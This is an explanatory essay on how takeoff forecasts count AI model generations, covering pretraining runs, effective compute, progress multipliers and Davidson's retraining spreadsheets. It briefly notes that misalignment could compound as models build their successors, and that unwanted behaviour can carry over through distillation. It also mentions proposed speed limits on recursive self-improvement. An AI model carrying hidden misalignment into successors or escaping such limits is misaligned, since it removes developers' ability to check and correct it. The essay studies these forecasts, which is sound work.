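# What counts as a new AI model generation in takeoff forecasts

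## Why forecasts speak of generations, and the terms needed to follow them

A generation of AI models is one step in a line of systems, each of which replaces the one before. The term matters most in forecasts of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating much of AI research to far exceeding human ability. These forecasts often describe each generation of AI helping to build the next, but forecasters have no agreed rule for where one generation ends and another begins.

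Two forecasters can agree about everything that happens in a year of AI progress, including how capable AI is at the end of it, and still report very different numbers of generations. Suppose that a company trains three large models from scratch during the year, and that on 300 days it puts a changed version of its best model into use, usually only slightly better than the one before. A forecaster who counts models trained from scratch reports three generations, about four months apart, while one who counts every changed version reports 300, little more than a day apart.

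The literature uses the term both ways. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) treat a new generation as a model that could take months to train. *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, is a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. Its researchers plan how to align "the next generation" (give it the goals they intend), but one of the models in the scenario gets new weights every day.

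### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. It is a neural network, a large set of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight. Training adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes, so whatever a model learns in training is stored in them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages, which often overlap.

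Pretraining begins once the developer has collected and cleaned the data. The network starts from random weights and learns to predict a huge body of text, images or other material. In *AI 2027*'s example, a network early in training has only a reflex to output "you" after "Pleased to meet", but after processing roughly an internet's worth of text, it has picked up a vast amount of knowledge and can imitate almost any author. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces the base model.

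Post-training is all training after pretraining. The developer may train the base model further on examples from one field, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward can come from human judgements or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Developers usually alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, rather than from larger models alone. If only a new pretraining run counts as a new generation, much of the improvement therefore happens between generations.

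During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. A release makes one checkpoint available to users, and training can continue afterwards. *AI 2027* calls the phrase "finishes training" a bit of a misnomer because developers keep training their models on additional data, or partially retrain them to patch a weakness. These later updates also keep a large model up to date without repeating the full pretraining run. A checkpoint can matter without a public release, since developers also deploy models internally for their own staff. Internal use is more important for takeoff because the speedup of AI research happens inside the company.

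One base model can yield many named models. A developer can post-train one copy as a chatbot and another on radiological images, then post-train the same base again a few months later with a better method and sell the result under a higher version number. Products also have their own names. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat interface, web access and content filters. Eth and Davidson describe the original ChatGPT as GPT-3.5 modified for dialogue and given an intuitive interface.

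### Takeoff and the software intelligence explosion

Each takeoff forecast sets its own start and end points. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the companion paper to *AI 2027*, starts at the "superhuman coder", a system that can do the coding work of AI research as well as the best human coder, but faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. It ends at artificial superintelligence, which is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The median estimate for the time between them is about a year, but with the start fixed at March 2027, the 80% interval for the end runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

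Tom Davidson's earlier report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, treats takeoff as a distance in capability that AI crosses at some speed. A forecast takeoff may be short because the speed is high or just because the distance is short, and neither quantity involves a number of generations.

In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates because AI improves algorithms, with little or no added hardware. Eth and Davidson use the strict version, in which the stock of hardware stays constant, and ask what happens once AI can do every task in AI research. Better AI does better research, which produces better AI. But researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each further improvement takes more effort. Progress accelerates only if the feedback outweighs these diminishing returns, and Eth and Davidson judge from historical data that it probably would. Kokotajlo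 and Lifland use a looser version, in which more efficient use of computing power is the main driver but not necessarily the only one.

"Software" here includes network architectures, training methods, data and scaffolding, which is the ordinary program code around a model that lets it use tools or work through a long task. Better scaffolding can improve what an AI system achieves without changing the model's weights, so even a forecaster who counts every weight update would miss this progress.

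### Effective compute and the progress multiplier

Effective compute puts gains from hardware and gains from software on one scale. It is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, relative to a reference year:

effective compute = physical compute × software efficiency

Physical compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. In Open Philanthropy's example, one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. A training run of 10^26 FLOP in 2025 would then have an effective compute of 10^27 FLOP in 2020 terms, a gain of one order of magnitude (OOM), or a factor of ten, with no additional chips. Effective compute works best as a measure while developers are improving and scaling up existing approaches. Davidson's framework assumes that they reach human-level AI this way rather than through a wholly new paradigm.

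The progress multiplier is how many times faster algorithmic progress is with AI help than without it. In *AI 2027* the leading company reaches a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026, so one week of research with AI brings as much algorithmic progress as 1.5 weeks without it. The multiplier excludes gains from adding chips but includes the time experiments take to run, so it is far lower than the speedup on any single task. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a superhuman coder would make writing code about 100 times faster but algorithmic progress only about five times faster, because researchers would still have to wait for results and decide what to try next.

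The multiplier is a relative speed, and people easily mistake it for an absolute one. Suppose the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 has been halving every year, and AI then raises the multiplier to 100, so that the cost halves every 3.65 days. In *AI 2027*'s version of this example, the cost halves perhaps five to ten times and then levels off, because human researchers would have reached the same limits after five to ten years. The faster researchers reach those limits in 18 to 37 days, since a high multiplier brings diminishing returns forward without removing them.

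Kokotajlo and Lifland's numbers show the same effect. They estimate that humans without AI help would need about four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, unless the two arrive together, and another 19 years to get to an AI researcher vastly better than any human. The multiplier rises from 5 to 25 over the first gap and from 25 to 250 over the second. Yet their median dates make each gap about four months long (March to July and July to November 2027). The second gap is no shorter because it requires more work, which offsets the faster research.

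Two other figures resemble progress multipliers but should be treated separately. The first is staff productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports a March 2026 poll of 130 of the company's research staff, in which the median respondent put their output at about four times what it would have been without AI. Anthropic considers that estimate somewhat high. The second is the acceleration of AI progress as a whole, from hardware and software together. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) starts from an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and concludes that AI accounts for a speedup of 1.7. It stresses that this is a much bigger change than making every employee 1.7 times as productive. Using the poll's 4 in a forecast that needs the 1.7 would therefore produce a far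 faster takeoff.

The multiplier stops making sense if AI eventually makes discoveries that unaided humans would never have made. Kokotajlo and Lifland concede that the ratio is infinite for such discoveries, and say they are not sure how to handle this.

### Four criteria for a generation

None of these quantities settles what a generation is. Forecasters use four main criteria:

- Under the pretraining criterion, a new generation begins when a developer trains a new base model from random weights.
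- Under the effective-compute criterion, a new generation begins each time the effective compute behind the best model has grown by a fixed factor, such as ten.
- Under the capability criterion, a new generation begins when a system first reaches the next tier in a list of named levels of ability, such as "superhuman coder".
- Under the weight-update criterion, a new generation begins whenever a developer puts a changed checkpoint into use.

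A single forecast can use more than one of them. For example, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines a tier called Automated Coder by what a company could do with it, then estimates how much effective compute a model needs to reach that tier. A model qualifies if the leading AI company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than give up AI for coding.

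Much of the confusion about generations comes from mixing up the pace of progress, the unit used to count it, and product names. Pace is how much AI improves in a given time, and forecasters can measure it without counting generations. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the AI 2027 scenario's quantitative predictions with what had happened and found progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised this to about 75%. Neither figure depends on how many models the scenario includes or what they are called.

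Forecasters choose the unit in which they measure progress. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* measures the size of the explosion in orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress and predicts at least several, while the sceptics Erdil and Barnett doubt that it would last for more than one. They disagree about how much progress would happen, but forecasters can also seem to disagree only because they use different units. If effective compute grows by six orders of magnitude in a year, a forecaster who starts a new generation at every factor of ten counts six generations, and one who starts a new generation at every factor of a thousand counts two, though both are describing the same growth.

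Product names are the easiest thing to count and probably the least informative. Anthropic has released Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, but the version numbers do not show whether the company pretrained a new base model for any of them. Outsiders often have no other way to find out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the public and policymakers know little about the development of most advanced models, especially those that companies use only internally.

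People want to count generations mainly to know how often a new model will need checking. Anthropic warns that misalignment, where a model departs from what its developers intend, is rare in present models but could compound as models build their successors. Human review of code has already become a bottleneck at the company.

The question also matters for policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human help. Anthropic itself will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, as Parekh (2026) points out in *AI*, a commentary on the plan. How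 much even the 14-day wait slows a company down depends on what counts as a new model. In the imaginary year with three pretraining runs and 300 updates, waiting after each pretraining run would take 42 days in total, while waiting after each update would take 4,200 days, more than eleven years, so daily updating would have to stop.

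## A generation as a fresh pretraining run

Under the pretraining criterion, a new generation begins when a developer deploys a new best system whose base model came from a completed pretraining run that started with random weights. Internal deployment is enough. Post-training before or after deployment does not start another generation, however much it improves the model.

This criterion is attractive mainly because a pretraining run is a discrete event. Each run has start and end dates and costs too much to begin by accident, so a company knows how many it has completed. EU guidelines on general-purpose models also count a model's life as starting with its large pretraining run.

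A fresh run also starts without any of the old network's weights, so bad behavior that the developers missed does not carry over automatically. The new network may still learn the same behavior from similar data. Because its weights are new, a company has to test it from the beginning, even if it tested the old network thoroughly.

The criterion also sets a minimum interval between generations. If each model helps to design its successor, the successor's pretraining run cannot start until the earlier model's run has finished. The interval is therefore at least as long as one run, plus any separate time for research and post-training. With back-to-back runs of 100 days, a company can complete only three in a year, however good its AI researchers are.

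Staggering training runs would produce base models more often, but it would not shorten the time between a model and the first successor it could help design. A company with two clusters could start a 100-day run every 50 days, alternating between them, and get a new base model every 50 days. But it would have to settle each design 50 days before the previous model was ready, so no model could help design its immediate successor. The company would in effect have two interleaved chains of models, each producing a new model every 100 days.

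*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by Toby Ord, examines how such a floor affects forecasts. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Ord uses "generation time" for the time it takes to go once round the feedback loop in which AI improves AI, even if the loop has no distinct generations of models. In many simple models of a software intelligence explosion, capability reaches infinity on a definite date, though hardly anyone expects this literally, since real limits would intervene. The infinity disappears if each loop takes some minimum time, because only finitely many loops then fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount of capability.

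Growth can still be very fast. If every run takes 30 days and produces a fourfold gain, twelve runs multiply the starting level by about 17 million in about a year. The minimum run length limits how many times gains can compound in a given period, so the speed of growth depends a good deal on how short a run can become.

### Trading efficiency for shorter runs

The length of a run depends on how much effective compute the developer wants to put into the model:

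run length = effective compute wanted ÷ (software efficiency × physical compute per day)

Suppose a cluster supplies 10^27 FLOP a day, and the first model took 10^29 FLOP, or 100 days. Researchers then make the algorithms ten times as efficient. The developer can run the cluster for another 100 days and get a model with ten times the effective compute, or it can match the old model in ten days. It can also split the gain with a run of about 32 days, which would give a model with 3.2 times the effective compute of the first.

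Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses this trade to work out how much retraining would delay a software intelligence explosion. Tom Davidson, who wrote the research note, describes it as rough. He starts with the number of times software efficiency must double before the pace of software progress doubles (N in the later tables). A low N means progress accelerates sharply. Davidson's central estimate is about 5 once AI has fully automated AI research, but he thinks N could be as low as 2 or higher than 10.

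N depends on the returns to research, r. As *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* defines it, doubling the research input multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. If the AI workforce also becomes more productive in proportion to software efficiency, a little algebra gives

N = r ÷ (r − 1)

so an r of 1.25 corresponds to Davidson's 5. When r is 1 or less, progress never accelerates. The formula is very sensitive just above that point, where an r of 1.1 gives an N of 11 and an r of 1.5 gives an N of 3. This is awkward, because the same article argues that the empirical work on the question has so far used flawed data and models.

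In the simplest model, better software immediately gives better AI, so the pace of progress doubles when research time halves, which takes five software doublings. Davidson adds a second step, in which the developer must train a new model before it benefits from the better software. Doubling the pace now requires halving the training time too. The developer does this with a sixth software doubling, which lets it train an equally capable model on half the compute and so in half the time. Retraining therefore raises N, the number of software doublings needed to double the pace, from 5 to 6.

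Suppose research for a new model takes 12 months and the training run takes three, so the interval between generations is 15 months. After six doublings, software is 64 times as efficient. A factor of 32 goes into more capable AI, which cuts the research to six months. The remaining factor of two cuts the run to six weeks, and the interval falls to seven and a half months. Six more doublings would halve it again.

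In this analysis, retraining does not stop progress from accelerating, and at the central estimate it makes acceleration take only about 20% longer. The extra doubling matters more in aggressive forecasts, where retraining might raise the number of doublings needed for the same acceleration from 2 to 3, or from 1 to 2.

Davidson probably overstates the delay by treating research and training as if they could not overlap, since researchers can keep improving algorithms during a run. He could also understate it by assuming that halving the compute halves the length of the run. That holds only if the developer can keep the whole cluster busy on the smaller job, and training is partly sequential because each update to the weights starts from the result of the last one. Davidson warns that if developers cannot parallelise training enough, retraining could slow the explosion much more.

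That is a real possibility at the scale Davidson has in mind. *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, from the AI trends research group Epoch AI, observes that developers can lengthen a run fairly easily. Adding chips is harder, because moving data becomes a bottleneck for runs beyond about 10^28 FLOP, and Davidson's numerical example starts with a run ten times that size. Much larger batches, in which the network processes more examples before each update, might overcome the problem.

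### The explosion with and without retraining

Davidson built two spreadsheets for that example. In both, a company has just used 10^29 FLOP over 100 days to train an AI that can do all of AI research. By then, software efficiency is doubling roughly every month, about ten times as fast as in early 2025, and the cluster that trained the model is free for other work.

In the first spreadsheet, the company spends all of this compute on research, and every discovery immediately improves the working AI. Davidson thinks this assumption suits better prompting, better tool use and cheaper ways of running a model, and perhaps fine-tuning (further training of an existing network). In the second, the company splits the compute equally between research and training, and the AI improves only as training with the improved algorithms accumulates.

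In the second spreadsheet, growth is slow at first. After 60 days, each FLOP of training does as much as four of the original ones, but total effective training has grown by a factor of only 1.6, because half a cluster working for 60 days adds little to what a whole cluster did in 100. The factor reaches 2.5 after 100 days and 13 after 200, according to the note's table (its text gives 100 for day 200, which does not fit). After that, feedback drives the growth, as a more productive AI finds better algorithms, which make each further day of training more effective.

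Davidson measures the length of each explosion as the number of months until the equations give infinite software efficiency. He also repeats the calculation with a first run of 30 days.

| N | Months without retraining | Months with retraining, 100-day first run | Months with retraining, 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

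Retraining makes the explosion take a little over three times as long if the first run lasts 100 days, and at least twice as long if it lasts 30 days. Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months if training still takes three months when the explosion begins. Only the bottom row is clearly faster, and he regards its parameters as very extreme. Software in that row also starts out doubling in half a month, compared with 1.4 months in the top row.

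Some of the delay may come from dividing compute rather than from waiting for new weights. Davidson gives both spreadsheets the same initial doubling time, which should cancel the difference at the start, but he does not separate the two effects.

The threefold delay is much larger than the 20% from the first analysis mostly because the spreadsheets start with longer training runs. In the first analysis, the developer gradually shortens its runs as research speeds up, so a 100-day run would have shrunk to about ten days by the time software progress was ten times faster. The spreadsheets instead combine the faster research with runs of the old length, as if automation had arrived suddenly. Even the 30-day version starts with runs three times as long as the first analysis would imply, so it makes sense that its delay falls in between. How much retraining matters therefore depends on whether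 automation arrives gradually or suddenly.

Despite its name, the retraining spreadsheet models a single network in endless training. The company keeps adding effective FLOP to one cumulative total, and the AI's productivity rises in step with that total. Because the company never starts again from random weights, there is only one generation by this criterion. It is produced in the first 100 days, and no new one follows in the next 16 months, even though software efficiency supposedly goes to infinity in that time.

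A true test would make the company discard the old weights and train every new model from scratch. Davidson mentions that Ege Erdil, one of the sceptics about a large software explosion, has made such a version, but doesn't give its results. If a training run has a minimum length, Ord's argument applies to any such version, and the curve cannot reach infinity on any date. The retraining columns can contain finite dates only because the spreadsheet adds improvements continuously to the old network.

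### How the assumptions of 2025 have held up

Davidson assumed that a frontier training run in early 2025 lasted three months, and that frontier models came one to two years apart.

Using data on 38 large language models, Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs have grown longer by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Across notable models of all kinds since 2010, excluding those fine-tuned from an existing base, it finds growth by a factor of 1.2 a year. Epoch AI also estimates a limit on how long runs should get. A developer that starts a run is committed to the chips and algorithms of that day, so a rival that waits can start with better ones and overtake it. If the value of a day's computing grows at a continuous rate g, no run should last longer than 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year and hardware at a given price by 1.35, which together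 make a day of training about four times as valuable each year. This gives a limit of 8.6 months, with a 90% range from 6.1 to 14.2.

On Epoch's trend, frontier runs reach the limit around May 2027, though the range for that date is also wide (August 2025 to September 2029). If run length grows 1.4 times a year until then, a typical run lasted about four months when Davidson wrote and will last more than seven by the end of 2026. This is an extrapolation, and companies rarely publish how long their runs last. If it is roughly right, three months is now too short, and an explosion that began abruptly would take longer than the 100-day column shows.

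The same formula gives a reason to expect shorter runs once progress speeds up. If algorithms double in efficiency every month, as they do at the start of Davidson's spreadsheets, 1/g is only about six weeks. A company that kept doing 100-day runs would waste compute, since it could finish sooner by waiting for better algorithms and then training briefly. This favours his first analysis, unless progress accelerates so suddenly that the company is already in the middle of a long run.

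The gap of one to two years is harder to judge, because "frontier model" can mean a new base or just a new release. The best-documented case, from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.5, fits the estimate. GPT-5.5 was OpenAI's first fully retrained base since GPT-4.5, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5*. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025. GPT-5.5 followed almost fourteen months later, on 23 April 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model*, 2026).

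The next gap may have been much shorter. OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*), just over four months after GPT-5.5. In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". That wording suggests a new base but doesn't establish one. If Astra has a new base, the interval has fallen well below a year, and OpenAI probably began its pretraining run before GPT-5.5 went on sale.

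### Inherited weights and abandoned runs

The definition sounds strict, but developers have several ways to make a new model that is neither clearly fresh nor clearly a continuation.

Continued pretraining is the simplest case. A developer takes an existing base model and resumes the original kind of training on more data. The network inherits all its weights, so under this criterion it is not a new generation, even if the second stage is far larger than the first. If a base model trained with 10^26 FLOP went through another 9 × 10^26, 90% of its training compute would come after the only run that counted as a new generation. One could amend the rule to count large enough continuations, but someone would have to pick the threshold, and the criterion would become a measure of compute.

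Engineers can also grow a trained network into a larger one, for instance by duplicating some of its layers and then training the whole. The strict rule doesn't count the result as a new generation, because it starts with much of what the smaller network had learned. The case for counting it looks better here, since the network has a different size and may include many weights that were random when the second stage began. But the exclusion is reasonable, because developers would use this method to avoid a full run, and the time a full run takes would then no longer set a minimum interval between generations. Agent-4 in the *AI 2027* scenario also fails the strict rule, because it starts as a copy of Agent-3.

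A weakness of this criterion is that the generation count could stop rising just when AI is improving fastest, if AI researchers find ways to reuse old weights instead of pretraining from scratch. They would have every reason to look for them during a software intelligence explosion, when a full pretraining run may be the slowest part of the feedback loop.

With distillation the difficulty is reversed. A developer trains a small network, the student, to imitate the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. When the student starts from random weights, it inherits no weights at all, but it does inherit behaviour, possibly including behaviour that nobody wanted. A student that is cheaper and weaker than its teacher does not begin a generation, because it does not replace the teacher as the company's best system. The answer is less comfortable when the teacher is too expensive for ordinary use and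 the student takes over most of its work. If the student becomes the best system that the company actually runs, it qualifies, though its abilities are largely second-hand. (Some students start from a trimmed copy of the teacher and fail the test outright.)

Starting from random weights is also far too common to mark a generation by itself. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) explains that, before a final run, companies run experiments at various scales and train models that they never release. Many of these start from random weights, and counting them all would give an enormous number of generations, so the definition also requires that the run be finished and that someone put the model to use.

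A failed run doesn't add to the number of generations, but it lengthens the interval between them. If a company abandons a 100-day run on its last day and then succeeds at the second attempt, at least 200 days separate the two generations. A successful model used only by the company's own staff still counts as a generation, so anyone who counts from public releases will undercount generations and overestimate the intervals between them.

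### The objection from post-training

Much of the recent improvement in AI has come without new base models. Between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI released GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, among others, and none of them had a fully retrained base. Someone who counted only fresh pretraining runs would have recorded no new OpenAI generation for almost fourteen months, even though the company's models improved a great deal in that time.

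Data limits help explain the shift. According to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), the quantity and quality of available data already limit the gains from scaling up pretraining to some extent. A shortage of good internet text slowed progress in 2025, but new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept the overall pace up. If that continues, fresh pretraining runs will account for a shrinking share of progress, and the interval between them will be a poor guide to how quickly models change.

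Davidson accepts a version of this objection. His retraining model leaves out post-training and improvements in how efficiently a model runs, which he says could allow a very fast takeoff without retraining from scratch. His results without retraining give a rough idea of that scenario. For an N of 3, an explosion driven wholly by such improvements would take about five months, while one that had to wait for training would take about 16. A mixture of the two should fall in between.

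Defenders of the criterion can reply that a new base model raises the level that post-training can reach. If a base model solves a kind of problem once in a thousand attempts, reinforcement learning can reward that success, but if it never solves the problem, there is nothing to reward. A stronger base occasionally solves some problems that the old one never did, so post-training can then improve on those too. On this view, a developer spends the months between fresh pretraining runs using up the potential of its latest base.

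In the fastest loops, an AI can redesign its own scaffolding in seconds, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same, because scaffolding is only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. Post-training has more room for gains because it changes the model itself, though nobody knows how much more.

Some discoveries are also useful only in a newly trained network. A developer can apply a better reinforcement-learning method to an existing model, but it usually cannot reuse old weights in a fundamentally different architecture. Forethought expects AI researchers to invent techniques as important as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Gains from such techniques would normally come with a new pretraining run.

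They might also make the run more work to prepare. Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of posts, tutorials and programs that explain or use it. No such material exists for a technique that an AI invented last week. The AI could write up its discovery for "the next generation's training data", but Forethought doubts that a few papers would be enough, because current models need many varied examples to master an idea. The developer would have to generate those examples first, which would lengthen the interval unless the work could be done during the previous run.

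The reply is therefore stronger for new designs than for larger versions of old ones, where the limits on data weaken it. It also doesn't show that the interval between fresh runs measures how often a model changes. Ord proposes that governments might require frontier developers to report their current generation times, especially those for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers. A company could then report a pretraining time of many months and a much shorter post-training time.

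## A generation as a fixed jump in effective compute

Under the effective-compute criterion, a new generation begins each time effective compute grows by a fixed factor, whether through more chips, a longer training run or better algorithms. The developer does not have to start again from random weights, so continued pretraining counts if it adds enough effective compute.

The arithmetic is simplest in OOMs, because multiplying two factors means adding their OOMs. Let J be the jump that defines a generation, g the growth of effective compute per year and G its total growth over some period, all in OOMs. Then

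generation interval in years = J ÷ g

generation count = G ÷ J

Suppose effective compute grows by one order of magnitude (OOM) a year. A 100-fold jump is 2 OOMs and takes 24 months. A fourfold jump, which Anthropic has used as a trigger for new safety tests, is 0.6 OOMs and takes 7.2 months. Four years of this growth contain two generations if a generation is a 100-fold jump, and between six and seven if it is a fourfold jump.

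A company has to compare each model with the one that began the current generation, not with the last one it deployed. If it makes 300 updates in a year and each raises effective compute by 1%, together they raise it almost 20-fold, which is enough for two fourfold generations, even though no single update comes close to quadrupling it.

### GPT-sized jumps

The formulas don't determine how big J should be. Forecasters base their sense of a natural size mainly on three OpenAI models, GPT-2 (2019), GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-4 (2023). Each new model used much more compute than the last and was obviously more capable, so people began to measure the distance to more advanced AI in GPT-sized jumps. Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy puts GPT-3's training run at about 300 times the size of GPT-2's, or 2.5 OOMs. A common rough figure for the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is 2 OOMs.

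Both figures are for physical compute. Algorithms also improved in the nearly three years between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so that step may have been closer to 3 OOMs of effective compute. This difference mattered in a 2023 online discussion about when AI would transform the economy. A commenter took a published forecast to mean that training an AI capable of this would require about 10^35 FLOP, 10 OOMs more than GPT-4. At 2 OOMs per jump, that meant five GPT-sized jumps, which the commenter thought was too many. The forecaster replied that jumps should be measured in effective compute, at perhaps 3 OOMs each, and that 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms was a better central estimate, which left only about 2.3 jumps. Much of the disagreement was about how much compute would be needed, but the change of unit alone would have reduced the five jumps to 3.3.

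Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used a larger unit in his 2024 essay. Its opening chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, treats the whole distance from GPT-2 to GPT-4 as one jump and argues that another like it could well produce AI as capable as human experts. His abstract for a talk at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) describes the jump as four years' progress from the abilities of a preschooler to those of a smart high-schooler. He expected another jump by 2027, with compute and algorithms each contributing about 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", or removing obstacles that keep a model from using its abilities, for example by turning a chatbot into an agent.

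These trends fall short of repeating the full jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. On the rough figures above, physical compute alone grew by 4.5 OOMs between those models, and four years of algorithmic progress at Aschenbrenner's rate would add another two. At 1 OOM a year, a second jump of 6.5 OOMs would take until late 2029. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* says he expects only another five OOMs by 2027, and *Summary of Situational Awareness* puts his forecast at 3 to 6 over four years, including unhobbling. His argument can still hold, because the jump he means is one in ability, and the OOMs are his evidence that it will happen again. But dividing his 3 to 6 OOMs into 100-fold generations gives between one and a half and three generations where he counts one.

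### Forecasts that contain no generations

Some of the best-known takeoff models have no generations in them at all. Davidson's 2023 model follows the effective compute of the largest training run, which is the product of three quantities:

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Takeoff in this model starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could automate all of them. Davidson's best guess is that AI at the end of takeoff needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI at the start, a gap of 4 OOMs, though he finds anything from 1 to 8 plausible. In one argument, he guesses that two more jumps the size of GPT-2 to GPT-3 might cross the gap, which would make it about 5 OOMs. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggest only about 2.

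The simulation advances in small time steps. At each step it calculates the effective compute of the largest training run, and from that the share of tasks AI can do. AI labour then adds to software research, chip research and the wider economy, so all three grow faster in the next step. No model is finished and replaced, and the simulation ignores the delay between developing an AI and deploying it.

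The median takeoff lasts about three years, with an 80% interval from 0.8 to 12.5. That median comes from many simulations with varied inputs, in which the median gap is 3.3 OOMs. With Davidson's best-guess inputs, including a gap of 4 OOMs, takeoff lasts about five years, so dividing 4 OOMs by three years would mix two different calculations. If a generation is a 100-fold increase in effective compute, the best-guess case has two generations in five years, an average of 30 months each, and the simulation medians give about 1.7 in three years, an average of 22 months each. Growth speeds up during takeoff, so the early generations would take longer than average and the late ones would be shorter.

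Davidson and Tom Houlden's 2025 model for Forethought, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, starts later, when an AI company can replace every human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that each think 30 times as fast. Hardware stays constant from then on. The model advances by doublings of software, and the time each one takes depends on the last:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

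Here r is the returns to research, and p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when research labour doubles. At the median values (r = 1.2, p = 0.3), each of the first doublings takes about 3% less time than the one before. The model lowers r a little after every doubling until it reaches zero, where software cannot improve further. With the median starting value, r drops below 1 about a sixth of the way to that limit, and progress slows from then on.

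Davidson and Houlden put the limit 6 to 16 OOMs above the starting point. They say effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so reaching the limit would take 6 to 16 years at that pace. The same distance is 3 to 8 generations if a generation is a 100-fold jump, or 10 to 27 if it is a fourfold jump. They give about a 60% chance that at least three years of progress at the recent pace will fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten will. Three years of progress is 3 OOMs, so the first forecast means at least one and a half 100-fold generations in a year, or at least five fourfold ones.

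The model's doublings are an unreliable way to count generations, because they aren't doublings of effective compute. A software doubling in this model is an improvement equivalent to the company being able to run twice as many AI researchers. Davidson and Houlden assume that such a doubling recently took three months, while training efficiency took six months to double. Confusing the two would double the count of software-driven generations.

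Their version with retraining hardly changes the results, because it uses the same adjustment as Davidson's first analysis of retraining, in which training runs shorten in step with research.

### Intervals when research speeds up

Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software and half to compute. Out of 1 OOM a year, each then contributes 0.5. If AI makes software progress ten times faster while compute keeps growing at its old rate,

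g = 0.5 + (10 × 0.5) = 5.5

A progress multiplier of 10 makes generations 5.5 times as frequent, not 10 times, because it applies to only half of the growth. The interval for a 100-fold jump falls from 24 months to 4.4 months, and the interval for a fourfold jump falls from 7.2 months to 40 days.

With hardware fixed, the other half of the growth in effective compute disappears. Davidson and Houlden estimate that full automation would at first make software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. The table shows the time between generations at these speeds, and includes a 1,000-fold jump for readers who think of a generation as the increase in effective compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

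| Situation | OOMs a year | Fourfold jump | 100-fold jump | 1,000-fold jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent pace | 1 | 7.2 months | 24 months | 36 months |
| Software 10 times faster, compute still growing | 5.5 | 40 days | 4.4 months | 6.5 months |
| Software 2 times faster, hardware fixed | 1 | 7.2 months | 24 months | 36 months |
| Software 8 times faster, hardware fixed | 4 | 55 days | 6 months | 9 months |
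| Software 32 times faster, hardware fixed | 16 | 14 days | 46 days | 68 days |

At the low end of the range, automating all of AI research only makes up for the lost growth in hardware, so the intervals between generations stay as long as they are today.

The shortest intervals between generations are shorter than a long pretraining run. At 5.5 OOMs a year, effective compute grows about 32-fold in the 100 days such a run takes. A company that improved its AI only through these runs, one after another, would pass two or three fourfold thresholds with each new model. It would train three or four models in a year for which the formula gives nine generations.

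### How well anyone can measure the growth

Growth in physical compute is easier to measure than progress in algorithms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, or 0.7 OOMs. To measure algorithmic progress, researchers estimate how much less compute a developer needs each year to reach the same ability. They usually collect data on the compute, performance and release date of many existing models, then try to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute.

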